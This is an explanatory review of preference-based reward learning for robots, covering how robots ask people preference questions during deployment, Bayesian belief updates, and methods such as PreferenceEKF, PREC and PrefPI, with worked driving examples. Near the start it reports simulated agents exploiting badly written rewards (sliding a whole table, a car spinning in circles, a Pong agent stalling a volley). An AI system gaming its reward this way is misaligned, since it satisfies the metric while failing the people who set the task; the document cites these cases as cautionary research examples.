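# Learning a robot's reward from preference questions asked during deployment

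## Why a deployed robot has to go on learning what people want

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by asking that person to choose between options. The robot might show two paths for its arm and ask which is better, or name two things it could do next. From the answers it learns a reward model, an estimate of how good a state, an action or a whole course of behaviour is to that person. It then acts to score well on that estimate. In most of the research, the robot asks its questions before it enters service. In a smaller and newer line of work, it also asks during tasks after deployment, and the answer changes what it does next.

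Training a robot in advance cannot cover everybody's preferences. *PrefPI* (2026), a method for adapting robots that handle objects, starts from a robot that can already complete a task and a user who would like it done faster, along a different path, or with a different end result. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), many people lack the expertise to specify a robot's behaviour formally, but they can rank several attempts. Researchers call the person who answers the robot's questions an expert, meaning someone who knows the goal or the domain but not necessarily robots.

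### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of a robot's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. For a self-driving car behind a slow lorry, the state is the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, and the actions are to overtake or to slow down. The probabilities describe how the traffic is likely to move after either action, and the reward is how well the passenger likes each moment of the ride. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

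The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. It can differ a good deal from the immediate reward. For example, pulling out to pass a lorry may be unpleasant for several seconds but still have a higher Q-value than staying behind it, because the road beyond is clear. A robot with correct Q-values need only take the action with the highest one.

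In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function by hand and trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites two simulated cases where this led to unintended behavior. A robot with a simple reward for sliding a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car with a reward for high speed learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road.

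No single reward function can suit every passenger, however well it is designed. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) therefore uses a family of reward functions, one for each value of a hidden task parameter, ω. In the paper's driving simulation, ω covers the preferred lane, attitude to lane changes, speed range, acceleration and following distance. In its experiments with a robot arm, ω is where the person wants an object pushed. The robot cannot observe ω, so it holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of ω given the answers so far.

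For the car behind the lorry, ω has just two possible values, since the passenger is either hurried or cautious. Before any question, the car's belief gives each a probability of one half. This is a simplified version of a scene from Myers and colleagues' simulation, in which a car is held up by the vehicle ahead, has no free lane on its left, and must either pass on the right or drop back. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

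| Passenger | Initial belief | Q-value of overtaking | Q-value of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A wrong guess lowers the reward by 0.5 with either passenger. Better cameras would not help, because even the exact position of every vehicle on the road would not reveal which passenger the car is carrying.

### Questions in place of demonstrations

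One way to find out what people want is to watch them do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain such demonstrations. But few people can steer a robot arm with many joints well enough to show what they mean. People also do not always want a robot to do as they do, so copying them can get their wishes wrong. Palan and colleagues, for example, cite a finding that people do not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they do.

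A preference question avoids both difficulties because the expert only has to choose the better of two options. In a trajectory question, the options are complete or partial courses of behaviour, such as two recorded drives along the same stretch of road. In an action question, they are two actions the robot could take now.

However, a choice between two options carries very little information. As Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a demonstration supplies an action for every state along the way, whereas a comparison shows only that one trajectory is better than another. Each two-way answer is worth at most one bit, so ten perfectly reliable answers could distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of passenger, and real answers are less reliable than that. The field therefore relies heavily on active learning, in which the learner picks its own questions. *Asking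 Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as choosing the most informative questions so that the robot learns as much as possible from only a few.

### How the robot interprets an answer

Suppose the car asks its passenger whether to overtake or slow down. A hurried passenger will probably choose to overtake, but people misread questions, answer carelessly, or have no strong view. A response model assigns a probability to each answer, given the task parameter. Myers and colleagues use this one:

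P(expert picks a₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(Q(a₂) − Q(a₁))))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two actions offered, the Q-values are those for the present state and this person's true ω, and β is the precision, which measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. If the two actions are equally good, the probability that the expert picks a₁ is one half. As the Q-value of a₁ rises above that of a₂, this probability approaches one, and it does so faster when β is higher. At β = 0 the expert is equally likely to pick either action, even if one is much better.

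With β = 4, the hurried passenger gives the answer that fits their type with probability 1/(1 + exp(4 × (0.5 − 1.0))) = 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The cautious passenger's Q-values have the same gap in the other direction, so that passenger also gives the fitting answer with probability 0.88. If the gap were only 0.1, this probability would be 0.60, and the car could conclude little from the answer. After each answer, the car updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

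The meaning of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every Q-value doubles, β must halve to keep the probabilities the same. Myers and colleagues choose β by hand to suit that scale and their own view of how accurately people judge actions, and they use β = 10 in all their experiments. With the numbers in the car example, that value would make the passenger right more than 99 times in 100, which seems optimistic for someone who has only glanced up from a phone.

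The formula is much older than its use in robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) identifies its version with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which estimates scores from paired comparisons, and likens it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. This version compares short clips of behaviour, so it uses the total reward over each clip in place of the Q-value. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap between the options grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This assumption caps the probability of any answer at 0.95 and lowers the car passenger's 0.88 to 0.84.

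### Learning between runs and learning within a run

Most methods use human feedback in a cycle. The robot runs its current policy, people give feedback on the run, and the robot stops while a training procedure adjusts the policy before the next run. Myers and colleagues consider this highly impractical for a robot already at work. In the lorry example, the car has already pulled out or braked by the time training on the passenger's answer finishes, so the answer cannot improve the decision that prompted the question. The cycle also tends to need more feedback than users supply. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes the preferences available at deployment as sparse and noisy, and proposes grouping similar users and pooling their answers into a limited set of policies.

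Learning within a run removes the need for retraining. Before deployment, designers train Q-values for many values of ω. During the run those Q-values stay fixed, and an answer changes only the belief about which of them apply. When the passenger picks overtaking, the probability of "hurried" goes up, the car pulls out, and it keeps the updated belief for the next lorry. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, reports a similar arrangement in humanoid robots, where users can change a preference without retraining if it enters the policy as an input or as an explicit limit on force.

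Learning within a run moves the work to the training stage, where the tasks must include something close to what the person turns out to want. Updating the car's beliefs cannot teach it a manoeuvre that none of its trained policies contains. Retraining can add new behaviour. *PrefPI* works in rounds, with people comparing trajectories that the robot has generated, and is intended to produce behaviour that the original policy could not. Average task time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds and throwing distance rose 4.5-fold, with task success still above 90%. These gains are a good reason to retrain a robot that has time between jobs. Learning within a run suits decisions that cannot wait, but the expert has to answer at once, which Myers and colleagues concede may be too much to assume in urban driving.

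A robot can also adapt without retraining or asking anything if the user tells it what to do. In *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to turn a preference stated in ordinary language into constraints on the steps of the task. The robot followed the stated preference 70.9% of the time in simulation and 92.5% on real hardware. This suits a user who knows what to ask for and thinks to say it. A passenger who has never considered how boldly a car should overtake may form a view only when the lorry appears and the car asks which option they prefer.

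### Different wishes and different surroundings

A robot's policy can stop working well because the person wants something else or because the surroundings differ from those in training. In the Markov decision process, a change in what the person wants changes the reward function, and a change in surroundings usually changes the transition probabilities. For example, the road may be wet, drivers in this city may leave smaller gaps, or a cup may be heavier than any in training. Myers and colleagues give both kinds of change as reasons for a robot to adapt, but in their formal set-up only the reward function depends on ω, and the transition probabilities stay the same.

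A preference question helps less when the robot can't represent the reason for the answer. Suppose a hurried passenger on an icy road answers a preference question by telling the car to slow down. She is in as much of a hurry as before, but the ice has lowered the Q-value of overtaking, even for her. A car whose Q-values come from dry roads has no way to represent the ice, so it will wrongly infer from her correct answer that she is cautious, and it may keep driving slowly behind lorries after the ice has gone.

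A learned reward model can also fail when the robot moves to a new environment. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that the reward function a robot learns depends strongly on the environments and trajectories it encountered in training. A model that fits a person's preferences well on motorways may fit them badly in a car park. In a humanoid robot, such an error can cause physical harm because, as *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* emphasises, preferences also govern how much force the robot applies.

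### How the methods developed

Learning from comparisons was already an active subject in 2012. That year, Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues each published methods for fairly small problems, with rewards built on hand-coded features. Sadigh and colleagues brought active learning to continuous robot motion in 2017. Their system generated its own pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of candidate reward functions as possible. In a driving simulation, it learned the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose or generate their questions this way.

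Working out such a question takes time, and the person has to wait for it. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) shortens the wait by producing questions in batches, ten at a time in its experiments, but needs more questions as a result. Palan and colleagues instead tried to reduce the number of questions by starting from a few demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. In their study, 15 people each spent about 30 minutes teaching a real robot arm a reaching task. All three methods learn a reward function before the robot uses it.

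Christiano and colleagues, also in 2017, replaced the hand-coded features with a deep neural network and tried much harder tasks. People compared video clips one to two seconds long. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks; with 5,500 comparisons, results on seven Atari games were mixed. The robotics result with human answers comes from a single run per task, and on two of the tasks one of the authors gave the answers. The paper calls its feedback "online" because comparisons keep arriving during training, but this all happens before deployment. The timing of the comparisons mattered, because when the researchers gathered them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. To choose questions, they picked clips on which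 several copies of the reward model disagreed, a method they called crude and that did worse than random choice on some tasks. They wrote that a system would ideally weigh the expected value of the information in each question, but left that to later work.

Research on robots that ask for help during a run developed separately, mostly in imitation learning, where a robot copies an expert's actions. ThriftyDAgger, a method from 2021, hands control to a human when the situation looks risky or unfamiliar, so it needs a person who can take over the controls. Earlier, in 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh used the expected value of information to decide what to ask, but they assumed that the robot could move to any state to ask its question there and that the expert would name the best action. Myers and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2023. Their robot asks an action question about its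 current state, and interrupts only when the answer's expected benefit to its next decision is large enough. They knew of no earlier method that learned from simple pairwise questions and also asked them during the run.

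## Representing the unknown reward and acting on it

A robot that asks questions in the middle of a task needs to represent its uncertainty about the reward and change its actions when its beliefs change. The representation can be anything from a short list of possible passengers to a neural network with thousands of parameters. In most of these forms, the belief is quick to update, but computing new behaviour from it can take much longer. This delay largely determines whether an answer can help during the run in which the expert gives it.

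### A library of tasks trained in advance

Myers and colleagues build their library of Q-values before deployment, using a method that depends on the task. In their simplest experiments, an agent crosses a grid of walls and lava to reach a goal square, ω, that only the expert knows. They find the Q-values for each possible goal by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle. For pushing objects, they train a single network for all goals, with the goal position as an input.

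When the robot enters service, its belief gives each task in the library a starting probability. The designer sets these probabilities from known frequencies, if there are any, and otherwise makes all the tasks equally likely. After an answer, the robot multiplies each task's probability by the chance that a person with that task would have answered this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

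new belief in ω ∝ old belief in ω × P(answer | ω)

Suppose the car behind the lorry asks its question and the passenger picks overtaking. With the invented Q-values used earlier and β = 4, a hurried passenger gives this answer with probability 0.88 and a cautious one with probability 0.12. Multiplying each by the initial probability of 0.5 for that type of passenger gives 0.44 and 0.06. These add up to 0.50, so the probability that the passenger is hurried becomes 0.44/0.50, or 0.88.

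The robot then takes the action with the highest Q-value after averaging over the belief:

chosen action = the a that maximises Σ belief(ω) × Q(s, a; ω), summed over all ω

For the car, the averages come out as follows.

| Answers so far | Belief in "hurried" | Averaged Q-value of overtaking | Averaged Q-value of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Overtake | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
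| Overtake, then overtake again | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Overtake, then slow down | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Before the question, the car has no reason to favour either action, and one answer is enough for it to choose. The last two rows assume the second answer comes at another lorry with the same Q-values. The formula treats every answer as independent evidence. That is reasonable for two different lorries, but a passenger who misreads a question may well misread it again ten seconds later, and the car would give both mistakes full weight.

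All of this takes little computation while the robot is working. Myers and colleagues gave their simulated car a library of 100 tasks, so processing an answer takes 100 multiplications and choosing among five driving actions takes 500 Q-values. Training takes most of the computation, because the number of possible tasks grows quickly with the number of parts in ω. The driving version has five parts, and four settings for each would make 1,024 combinations. A sampled library leaves out most of these, so the method relies on some task in the library being close enough to what the real passenger wants.

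### Two weaknesses of averaged Q-values

Averaging puts different people's rewards on one scale, but their answers provide little information about what that scale should be. Suppose the designer had trained the hurried task with rewards twice as large, so that its Q-values were 2.0 for overtaking and 1.0 for slowing down. A hurried passenger's preferences would be the same. But the car, with its belief still at one half, would average 1.15 for overtaking and 0.90 for slowing down, and it would pull out without asking. The training tasks therefore need comparable reward scales, or the task with the largest rewards will tend to determine what the robot does whenever it is unsure.

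The rule also overestimates future reward. Each Q-value is calculated for a robot that knows ω and acts well on it from the next step onwards, and averaging the values does not remove that assumption. Suppose a robot has a parcel for one of two rooms but does not know which. It can leave the parcel at the front desk for a certain reward of 0.7, or drive on to a junction between the rooms. Whichever room is right, a robot that knew it would get 1.0 by driving on, so the average is also 1.0 and the robot sets off. At the junction it still does not know which room is right. If it guesses, it delivers to the right room half the time and gets 0.5 on average, less than the 0.7 it would have got at the desk.

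Myers and colleagues accept this error because an exact method would require computing a new policy for every possible belief. They also argue that the error may do less harm than it seems to, because the overestimate arises where the tasks will later call for different actions, and a question is likely to be worth asking there. A robot that can ask at the junction does get close to 1.0. This argument depends on an expert being available when the robot reaches the junction.

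### When averaging actions helps nobody

A car with five possible actions can compare the averaged Q-value of each, but a robot arm can push in any direction, so it cannot check every action. For continuous actions, Myers and colleagues use the trained policies. Each policy outputs an action for its own value of ω, and the robot executes the average of these actions, weighted by the belief.

Averaging the policies for different goals, weighted by the robot's belief in each goal, can fail when the goals call for opposite sideways movements. Suppose a cup belongs either ahead and to the left or ahead and to the right, with equal probability. One policy pushes 0.7 to the left and 0.7 forward, and the other pushes 0.7 to the right and 0.7 forward. Their average is 0.7 forward with no sideways movement, so the cup passes between the goals. If the robot's belief in the goal on the right is 0.88,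 the push points 37 degrees to the right of straight ahead when it should point 45. The error is largest when the robot is least certain of the goal, and shrinks as it becomes more certain.

Averaging Q-values would handle the same uncertainty better. A push to the left might be worth 1 for one goal and 0 for the other, an average of 0.5, while a push that ends between the goals is worth little for either. A designer could average the Q-value of each policy's proposed action over all the tasks, then execute the action with the highest average. With 100 tasks, this requires 10,000 Q-values per step, which a small network can compute.

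The reward also determines whether the middle is a bad place to stop. If the person's loss grows with the square of the cup's distance from the goal, stopping halfway is the best compromise for a robot that cannot find out more. But if the cup only counts when it is inside the marked square, stopping halfway has no value to anyone. In the simulated pushing task, the method of Myers and colleagues still scored higher than the two alternatives they tried. Being able to ask questions probably helped the robot, since one answer about left or right would remove most of the problem.

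### A person the library does not contain

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the tasks in the library, so a missing task stays at zero probability however many answers the robot receives. A robot whose library lacks the correct task may show no sign of doubt.

This passenger gets carsick. She does not care how long the journey takes, but she wants the car to avoid sudden movements, so she prefers overtaking when the road is clear and slowing down when overtaking would mean swerving. After ten lorries she has picked overtaking six times and slowing down four times. If the car's Q-values are the same each time, each choice of overtaking multiplies the odds of "hurried" by exp(2), about 7.4, and each choice of slowing down divides them by the same amount. The four choices of slowing down cancel four of the choices of overtaking, and the remaining two put the car's belief in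 "hurried" at 0.98. After thirty answers in the same proportion, that belief is above 0.99999 even though it is false, and more answers in that proportion would raise it further.

The answers do suggest that none of the listed tasks fits well. According to the response model, a truly hurried passenger would choose slowing down four or more times out of ten in only about 2% of cases. But the update compares the tasks only with each other, so the car will not detect the poor fit unless a designer adds a separate check. This check could be an option to reject the whole list. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) includes such an option in a prompt that asks a model to judge a robot's possible behaviours against the user's instruction. If none of them fully meets what the user intends, the model must choose "an option not listed here". This choice shows that the robot should not rely on its list,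 but somebody still has to supply the missing behaviour.

### Weights on chosen features

Designers can cover more people by replacing the list of tasks with a formula. They choose a few measurable features of a trajectory, such as the time it saves and how smoothly the car moves, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, each φ is the value of one feature, and the weights w are the unknown task parameter. Much of the early work on preference questions, including the 2017 driving system of Sadigh and colleagues, used this form. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses it to create simulated test users. For two of its simulated robots, a user's score for a run combines stable posture, a consistent direction and closeness to a target speed, using weights that add up to one.

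Suppose a passenger divides a total weight of one between time saved and comfort. Trajectory A scores 0.9 for time and 0.2 for comfort, and trajectory B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If w is the weight on time, the reward of A exceeds that of B by 1.2w − 0.6, so a passenger who never makes mistakes picks A exactly when w is above one half. If the robot initially considers all weights between 0 and 1 equally likely, that passenger's choice of A would rule out the lower half of the range and raise the average weight to 0.75. Real passengers sometimes answer incorrectly, so their choice of A makes the lower weights less likely but still possible.

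A continuous range of weights will not fit in a table, so the robot represents its belief by a sample of perhaps 1,000 weight vectors. After each answer, it draws a new sample in which the vectors that predicted the answer well appear more often. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a trajectory's average reward over the whole belief equals its reward under the average weights. The robot can therefore compute the average weights once and use a motion planner to find the trajectory that scores best under them. Because the planner scores whole trajectories, it does not produce the push between two goals unless that push has the highest average reward.

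After an answer, the robot can plan a new motion without any reinforcement learning, but it needs a model of how its surroundings will move and a planner fast enough to use on the spot. It needs few answers because there are only a few weights to learn. However, someone has to choose the right features. If nobody included sudden sideways movement, no set of weights will describe the carsick passenger, although an expert who can name the missing feature could help. A weighted sum also limits which preferences the robot can represent. For example, no weight on speed can describe a passenger who likes 110 km/h better than both 90 and 130. The designer can add the distance from 110 as a feature, but only after finding out that 110 is the preferred speed.

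### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can represent the reward without a fixed formula. It is a probability distribution over functions, based on the assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards. The designer still chooses what to measure, but the person's answers determine how the reward depends on those measurements. Bıyık and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to preference questions in 2020.

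Suppose the passenger prefers 110 km/h to 130. In a standard version that starts with a reward estimate of zero everywhere, the most probable reward function after this answer is

r(x) = g × (k(x, 110) − k(x, 130))

where x is a speed, k measures how similar two speeds are, and g is a positive number that depends on the response model. The estimate rises around 110 and falls around 130. It stays at zero at 120, which is equally similar to both, and hardly moves at 60, which is similar to neither. A second answer preferring 110 to 90 produces a peak near 110, and nobody had to suggest that number in advance.

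This freedom requires more answers, because the robot learns from each one mainly about speeds close to those in the question. With five or six measurements instead of one, there are far more combinations of values to cover. The time for the exact calculation also grows with the cube of the number of trajectories in the comparisons, so ten times as many questions can take about a thousand times as long. This hardly matters with a few dozen questions. The robot still needs a planner to turn the estimated reward into motion.

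### Neural reward models

A neural network can find its own features in the raw measurements of the robot's state, but keeping a belief over neural networks is hard. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, say this is why Bayesian methods were adopted earlier with weighted sums and Gaussian processes. To choose an informative question, the robot has to sample many reward models from its belief, which is easy with five weights but very hard with thousands. For example, a network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 adjustable parameters. A Gaussian belief over them needs a table of nearly 29 million entries to describe how the parameters vary together.

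The usual way around this is to train an ensemble of reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and use disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks gives only five samples of what the reward might be, and the version that Zhou and Biyik tested trains all five further on all the answers so far after each new answer.

Their own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a belief over a much smaller set of numbers. They first train the network on a small set of labelled comparisons and record how its parameters move during this training. From those movements they extract 200 directions in which the network varies most, and from then on it can change only along these:

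θ = Az + θ*

Here θ is the full set of network parameters, θ* is their value at the end of initial training, the fixed matrix A holds the 200 directions, and z gives the distance to move along each one. The robot's belief is a Gaussian over z, so its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. To sample a reward model, the robot draws a value of z and uses it to compute the parameters of a complete network.

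An extended Kalman filter updates the belief about z, treating each answer as a noisy measurement. Engineers have long used such filters to track quantities they can't observe directly, such as a vehicle's position. The filter predicts the expert's answer, compares it with the actual answer, and shifts the belief in proportion to the difference. The size of the shift also depends on how uncertain z is and how noisy the answers are.

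An example with one number shows how the update works. Let z be the amount by which option A is better than option B, with a current estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. The filter predicts that the expert will pick A with probability 0.5. Near zero, this probability rises by 0.25 for each unit of z. The noise variance is that of a fair coin toss, which is also 0.25. The step size is therefore 1 × 0.25 / (0.25² × 1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the expert picks A, the filter scores the answer as 1, the estimate moves to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the variance falls to 0.8. The predicted probability that the expert will pick A again is now about 0.60. PreferenceEKF does the same calculation with 200 numbers for each new answer, without reprocessing the old ones.

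Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble and three other methods on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method could ask 60 questions about clips of 50 steps. Across the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as the others, and it trained about five times faster than the ensemble. It could draw 100 reward models while the ensemble had five, but it remained ahead when the researchers limited every method to five.

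In these main experiments, a program answered the questions using the true rewards and the same response model that the methods assumed. This favoured the methods because the pattern of mistakes they assumed was correct by construction. None of the methods predicted answers from crowds of real people well, which the researchers attribute to differences between the people. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can describe uncertainty about one person's wishes but not a population split between two opposite wishes. Zhou and Biyik say their method is mainly meant for a single person.

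PreferenceEKF also gives the robot no way to act immediately on what it has learned. After the questions, the researchers used each learned reward to label stored trajectories and trained a policy on them for a million steps. An answer can therefore change the reward model almost at once, while the new policy still comes much too late for the lorry. The extra accuracy also made little difference to behaviour. Policies trained on rewards from each of the five methods performed about equally well, and either matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. A rougher reward model may be good enough for this kind of offline training. PreferenceEKF would be more useful during a run if a planner could use its reward model directly, or if the robot already had policies trained for many rewards.

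### One reward for each group of users

Retraining for every user multiplies the work, including checking that each policy is safe. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* gives the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could hardly repeat all that for each patient. The paper's method, PREC, trains a small number of policies and gives each user the one for their group.

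In PREC, each user labels single clips good or bad instead of answering preference questions. PREC first trains a network on all users' clips, without the labels, to predict how an action will change the robot's state. Careless labels therefore can't distort the network's representation of the robot's movements. PREC then adds one small reward model per group and alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels and retraining each reward model on its members' labels. The retraining also gives a small weight to users in other groups, so that a group with only two or three people does not overfit to their mistakes. Once the groups are stable, PREC trains one policy per group with offline reinforcement learning.

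The assignment step is Bayes' rule again, with the group in place of ω. Even a slight difference between two reward models becomes decisive over many labels. If one model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a user's 50 labels and another assigns 0.6, the odds in favour of the better model are more than 2,000 to 1. The labels are enough to choose between models that other people have helped to train, even though they are too few to train a good reward model for that user alone.

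The experiments used 30 scripted users and four simulated walking robots. With 50 labels from each user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how cleanly the groups separate, where 1 is best. The best alternative scored 0.27, although the researchers had given it the features they used to build the users' preferences. With two groups, the scores were almost the same, at 0.64 for PREC and 0.62 for the best alternative. When the labels had no mistakes, policies for three or five groups also served the users better than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user. This advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% and then 28% of the labels.

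Scripted users are easier to group than people because they apply only three fixed criteria. PREC also does all its learning before deployment, but its output closely resembles the library of Myers and colleagues, with a handful of reward models and a policy for each. A robot could start by giving every group equal probability, then ask a new user a few questions to find which group they belong to. Members of the same group would still get identical behaviour, even where their preferences differ.

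### Large pretrained robot policies

Many recent robots start from a policy that someone else has trained. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. An ordinary model of this kind has no ω and no belief about its user. A preference can reach it through the instruction, further training, or some outside influence on its movements while it runs.

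Stating a preference in the instruction does not seem to be enough to make a robot follow it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 312 simulated household tasks that measures whether a robot respects a preference as well as whether it finishes the task. For example, a user might want a mug placed with its handle outwards, or kept away from one part of the table. Current models had trouble following such preferences when they were only added to the instruction. Models could learn a preference from demonstrations, but they still struggled to apply preferences to new tasks, combine two of them, and handle conflicts.

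Much research has therefore gone into further training on human feedback. A common method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy itself to make the preferred action more probable relative to the rejected one. *FlowPRO* (2026) addresses a known fault in this method: training can reduce the probability of both actions. If the preferred action falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but the robot takes it half as often. *FlowPRO* adds a term to the training objective that holds the policy in place. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) also adapts preference optimization to vision-language-action models, and reweights the training data partly because a robot often cannot undo its actions. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor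 Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) compares several such methods for teaching a pretrained policy how a particular user likes clothes folded, and reports that they work better than ordinary training on the same kind of demonstrations.

Some feedback comes from people who step in while the robot is moving. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), an operator sees a preview of the robot's next movements and takes control when they look wrong. The policy keeps generating predictions during the takeover, and the method pairs these predictions with what the operator did instead. The correction helps immediately, but the policy learns from the pairs only in later training.

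*PrefPI* shows what this training can achieve and how much computation it needs. In each round, the user selects the best runs from a batch. The policy then learns to generate movements in two modes, the first imitating the selected runs and the second imitating all the successful runs so far. To produce new behaviour, the method starts from the second mode and moves towards the first, but goes several times further than the difference between them, which lets the robot go beyond anything it has done before. On a real arm, three rounds of 50 runs raised the height at which the robot carried an object from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In simulation, each round took 3,000 training steps and adjusted about 467 million parameters.

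Pushing a policy this far can damage its basic skill. In simulation, the more aggressive changes reduced task success by 20% to 30%, and with a smaller policy, success on one task fell to roughly 30%. The variety in the original policy limits how far feedback can safely push it. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations that lifted a bowl to between 12.5 and 17.5 cm, and another on lifts to between 14 and 16 cm. After feedback, the policy trained on the wider range lifted the bowl to about 24 cm with more than 85% success, while the other reached only about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time.

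A preference model can also influence a policy without changing it. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a policy that generates each short sequence of actions by refining random noise in small steps. They trained a separate preference model on 50 episodes per task in which a person took over for a few seconds, treating the person's actions as better than those the policy would have generated from the same state. During later runs, this model shifts every refinement step towards actions that it scores more highly. On four tasks that involved inserting plugs and connectors, success rose from 69% to 90.5%, compared with 84.5% when the policy itself was trained on the interventions. This difference is 12 successes in 200 trials and could be partly luck, but using the preference model leaves the original policy intact.

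Tang and colleagues call this guidance at test time. Both networks stay fixed, so the robot learns nothing during the run. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) steers an unchanged policy with a set of costs in strict order of importance, and the robot does not learn the user's wishes during the run here either. It can satisfy new requirements without retraining, provided that someone has already written them as costs.

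Some recent household assistants do learn within a run. They choose the steps of a chore and ask the user about them in ordinary language. In *ADAPT* (2025), an agent can ask a question at any step, and everything the user has said so far helps determine its next action. For instance, it may learn before pouring that the user wants dairy-free milk. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is closer to the method of Myers and colleagues because its agent keeps an explicit belief over preference profiles. To judge a possible question, the agent samples some of these profiles, prompts a language model to answer as a user with each profile would, and updates the belief for each simulated answer. In both systems, the user's answer changes what the agent does next without retraining.

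A designer could try to apply the same idea to movement by combining a large pretrained policy with a small library of preference models, each trained on a different kind of user. *PreferenceFlow* uses a single preference model. Each answer would change how much weight each model has in guiding the policy, and the policy itself would stay unchanged. But if the robot simply added up the weighted guidance, the models for two equally likely kinds of user who wanted the cup on opposite sides could cancel each other out, and the policy would act as if neither had a preference.

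## What the expert is asked and what the expert knows

The robot's belief improves only if the expert's answers reflect what that person wants, which depends on what the person knows. A passenger who is certain that she is in a hurry knows her goal. To choose between overtaking and slowing down, she also has to know what each action will lead to, because pulling out gains nothing if there is a long queue in front of the lorry. She may also know that sudden sideways movement matters to her, even if the car doesn't measure it. People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a surgeon knows where a robot should hold an instrument, but may not know which joint movements will get it there.

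In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) observed such a gap among 31 people who drew traffic rules on a map of an industrial site. Participants marked roads, slow zones and areas that transport robots should avoid. The system treated each rule as a feature of a route, with a weight representing the time saving that would justify breaking it. It then asked participants to choose between two routes up to 20 times, showing each route's duration and the rules it broke. Thirty participants accepted at least one alternative to the route that followed their rules, and on average they chose the alternative 44% of the time. The revised rules improved performance, measured by travel time, by 14% on average. Participants could identify the parts of the site that mattered, but many had misjudged how their rules would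 affect a journey, and the displayed durations gave them that information.

A robot should not need each user to supply knowledge that is common to all of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, point out that a robot trained from scratch on one user's preferences uses much of that feedback to learn the basic task. They start from a policy that can already do the task, keep it fixed, and use the feedback only to adjust its actions to the user's preferences.

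### Five forms of input

Each form of input requires different knowledge and skill from the person.

| Form of input | What the person must know | Effort and skill | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action question | The goal, and what each action will lead to | One quick choice | At most one bit |
| Trajectory question | The goal | Watching two clips, then one choice | At most one bit |
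| Demonstration | The goal, and how to operate the robot | Skilled control from start to finish | An action for every state along the way |
| Physical correction | The goal, and a better motion close to the planned one | A push, within reach of the robot | A motion the person prefers to the planned one |
| Naming or teaching a feature | What matters in the situation | A description or some examples | A new quantity that the reward can depend on |

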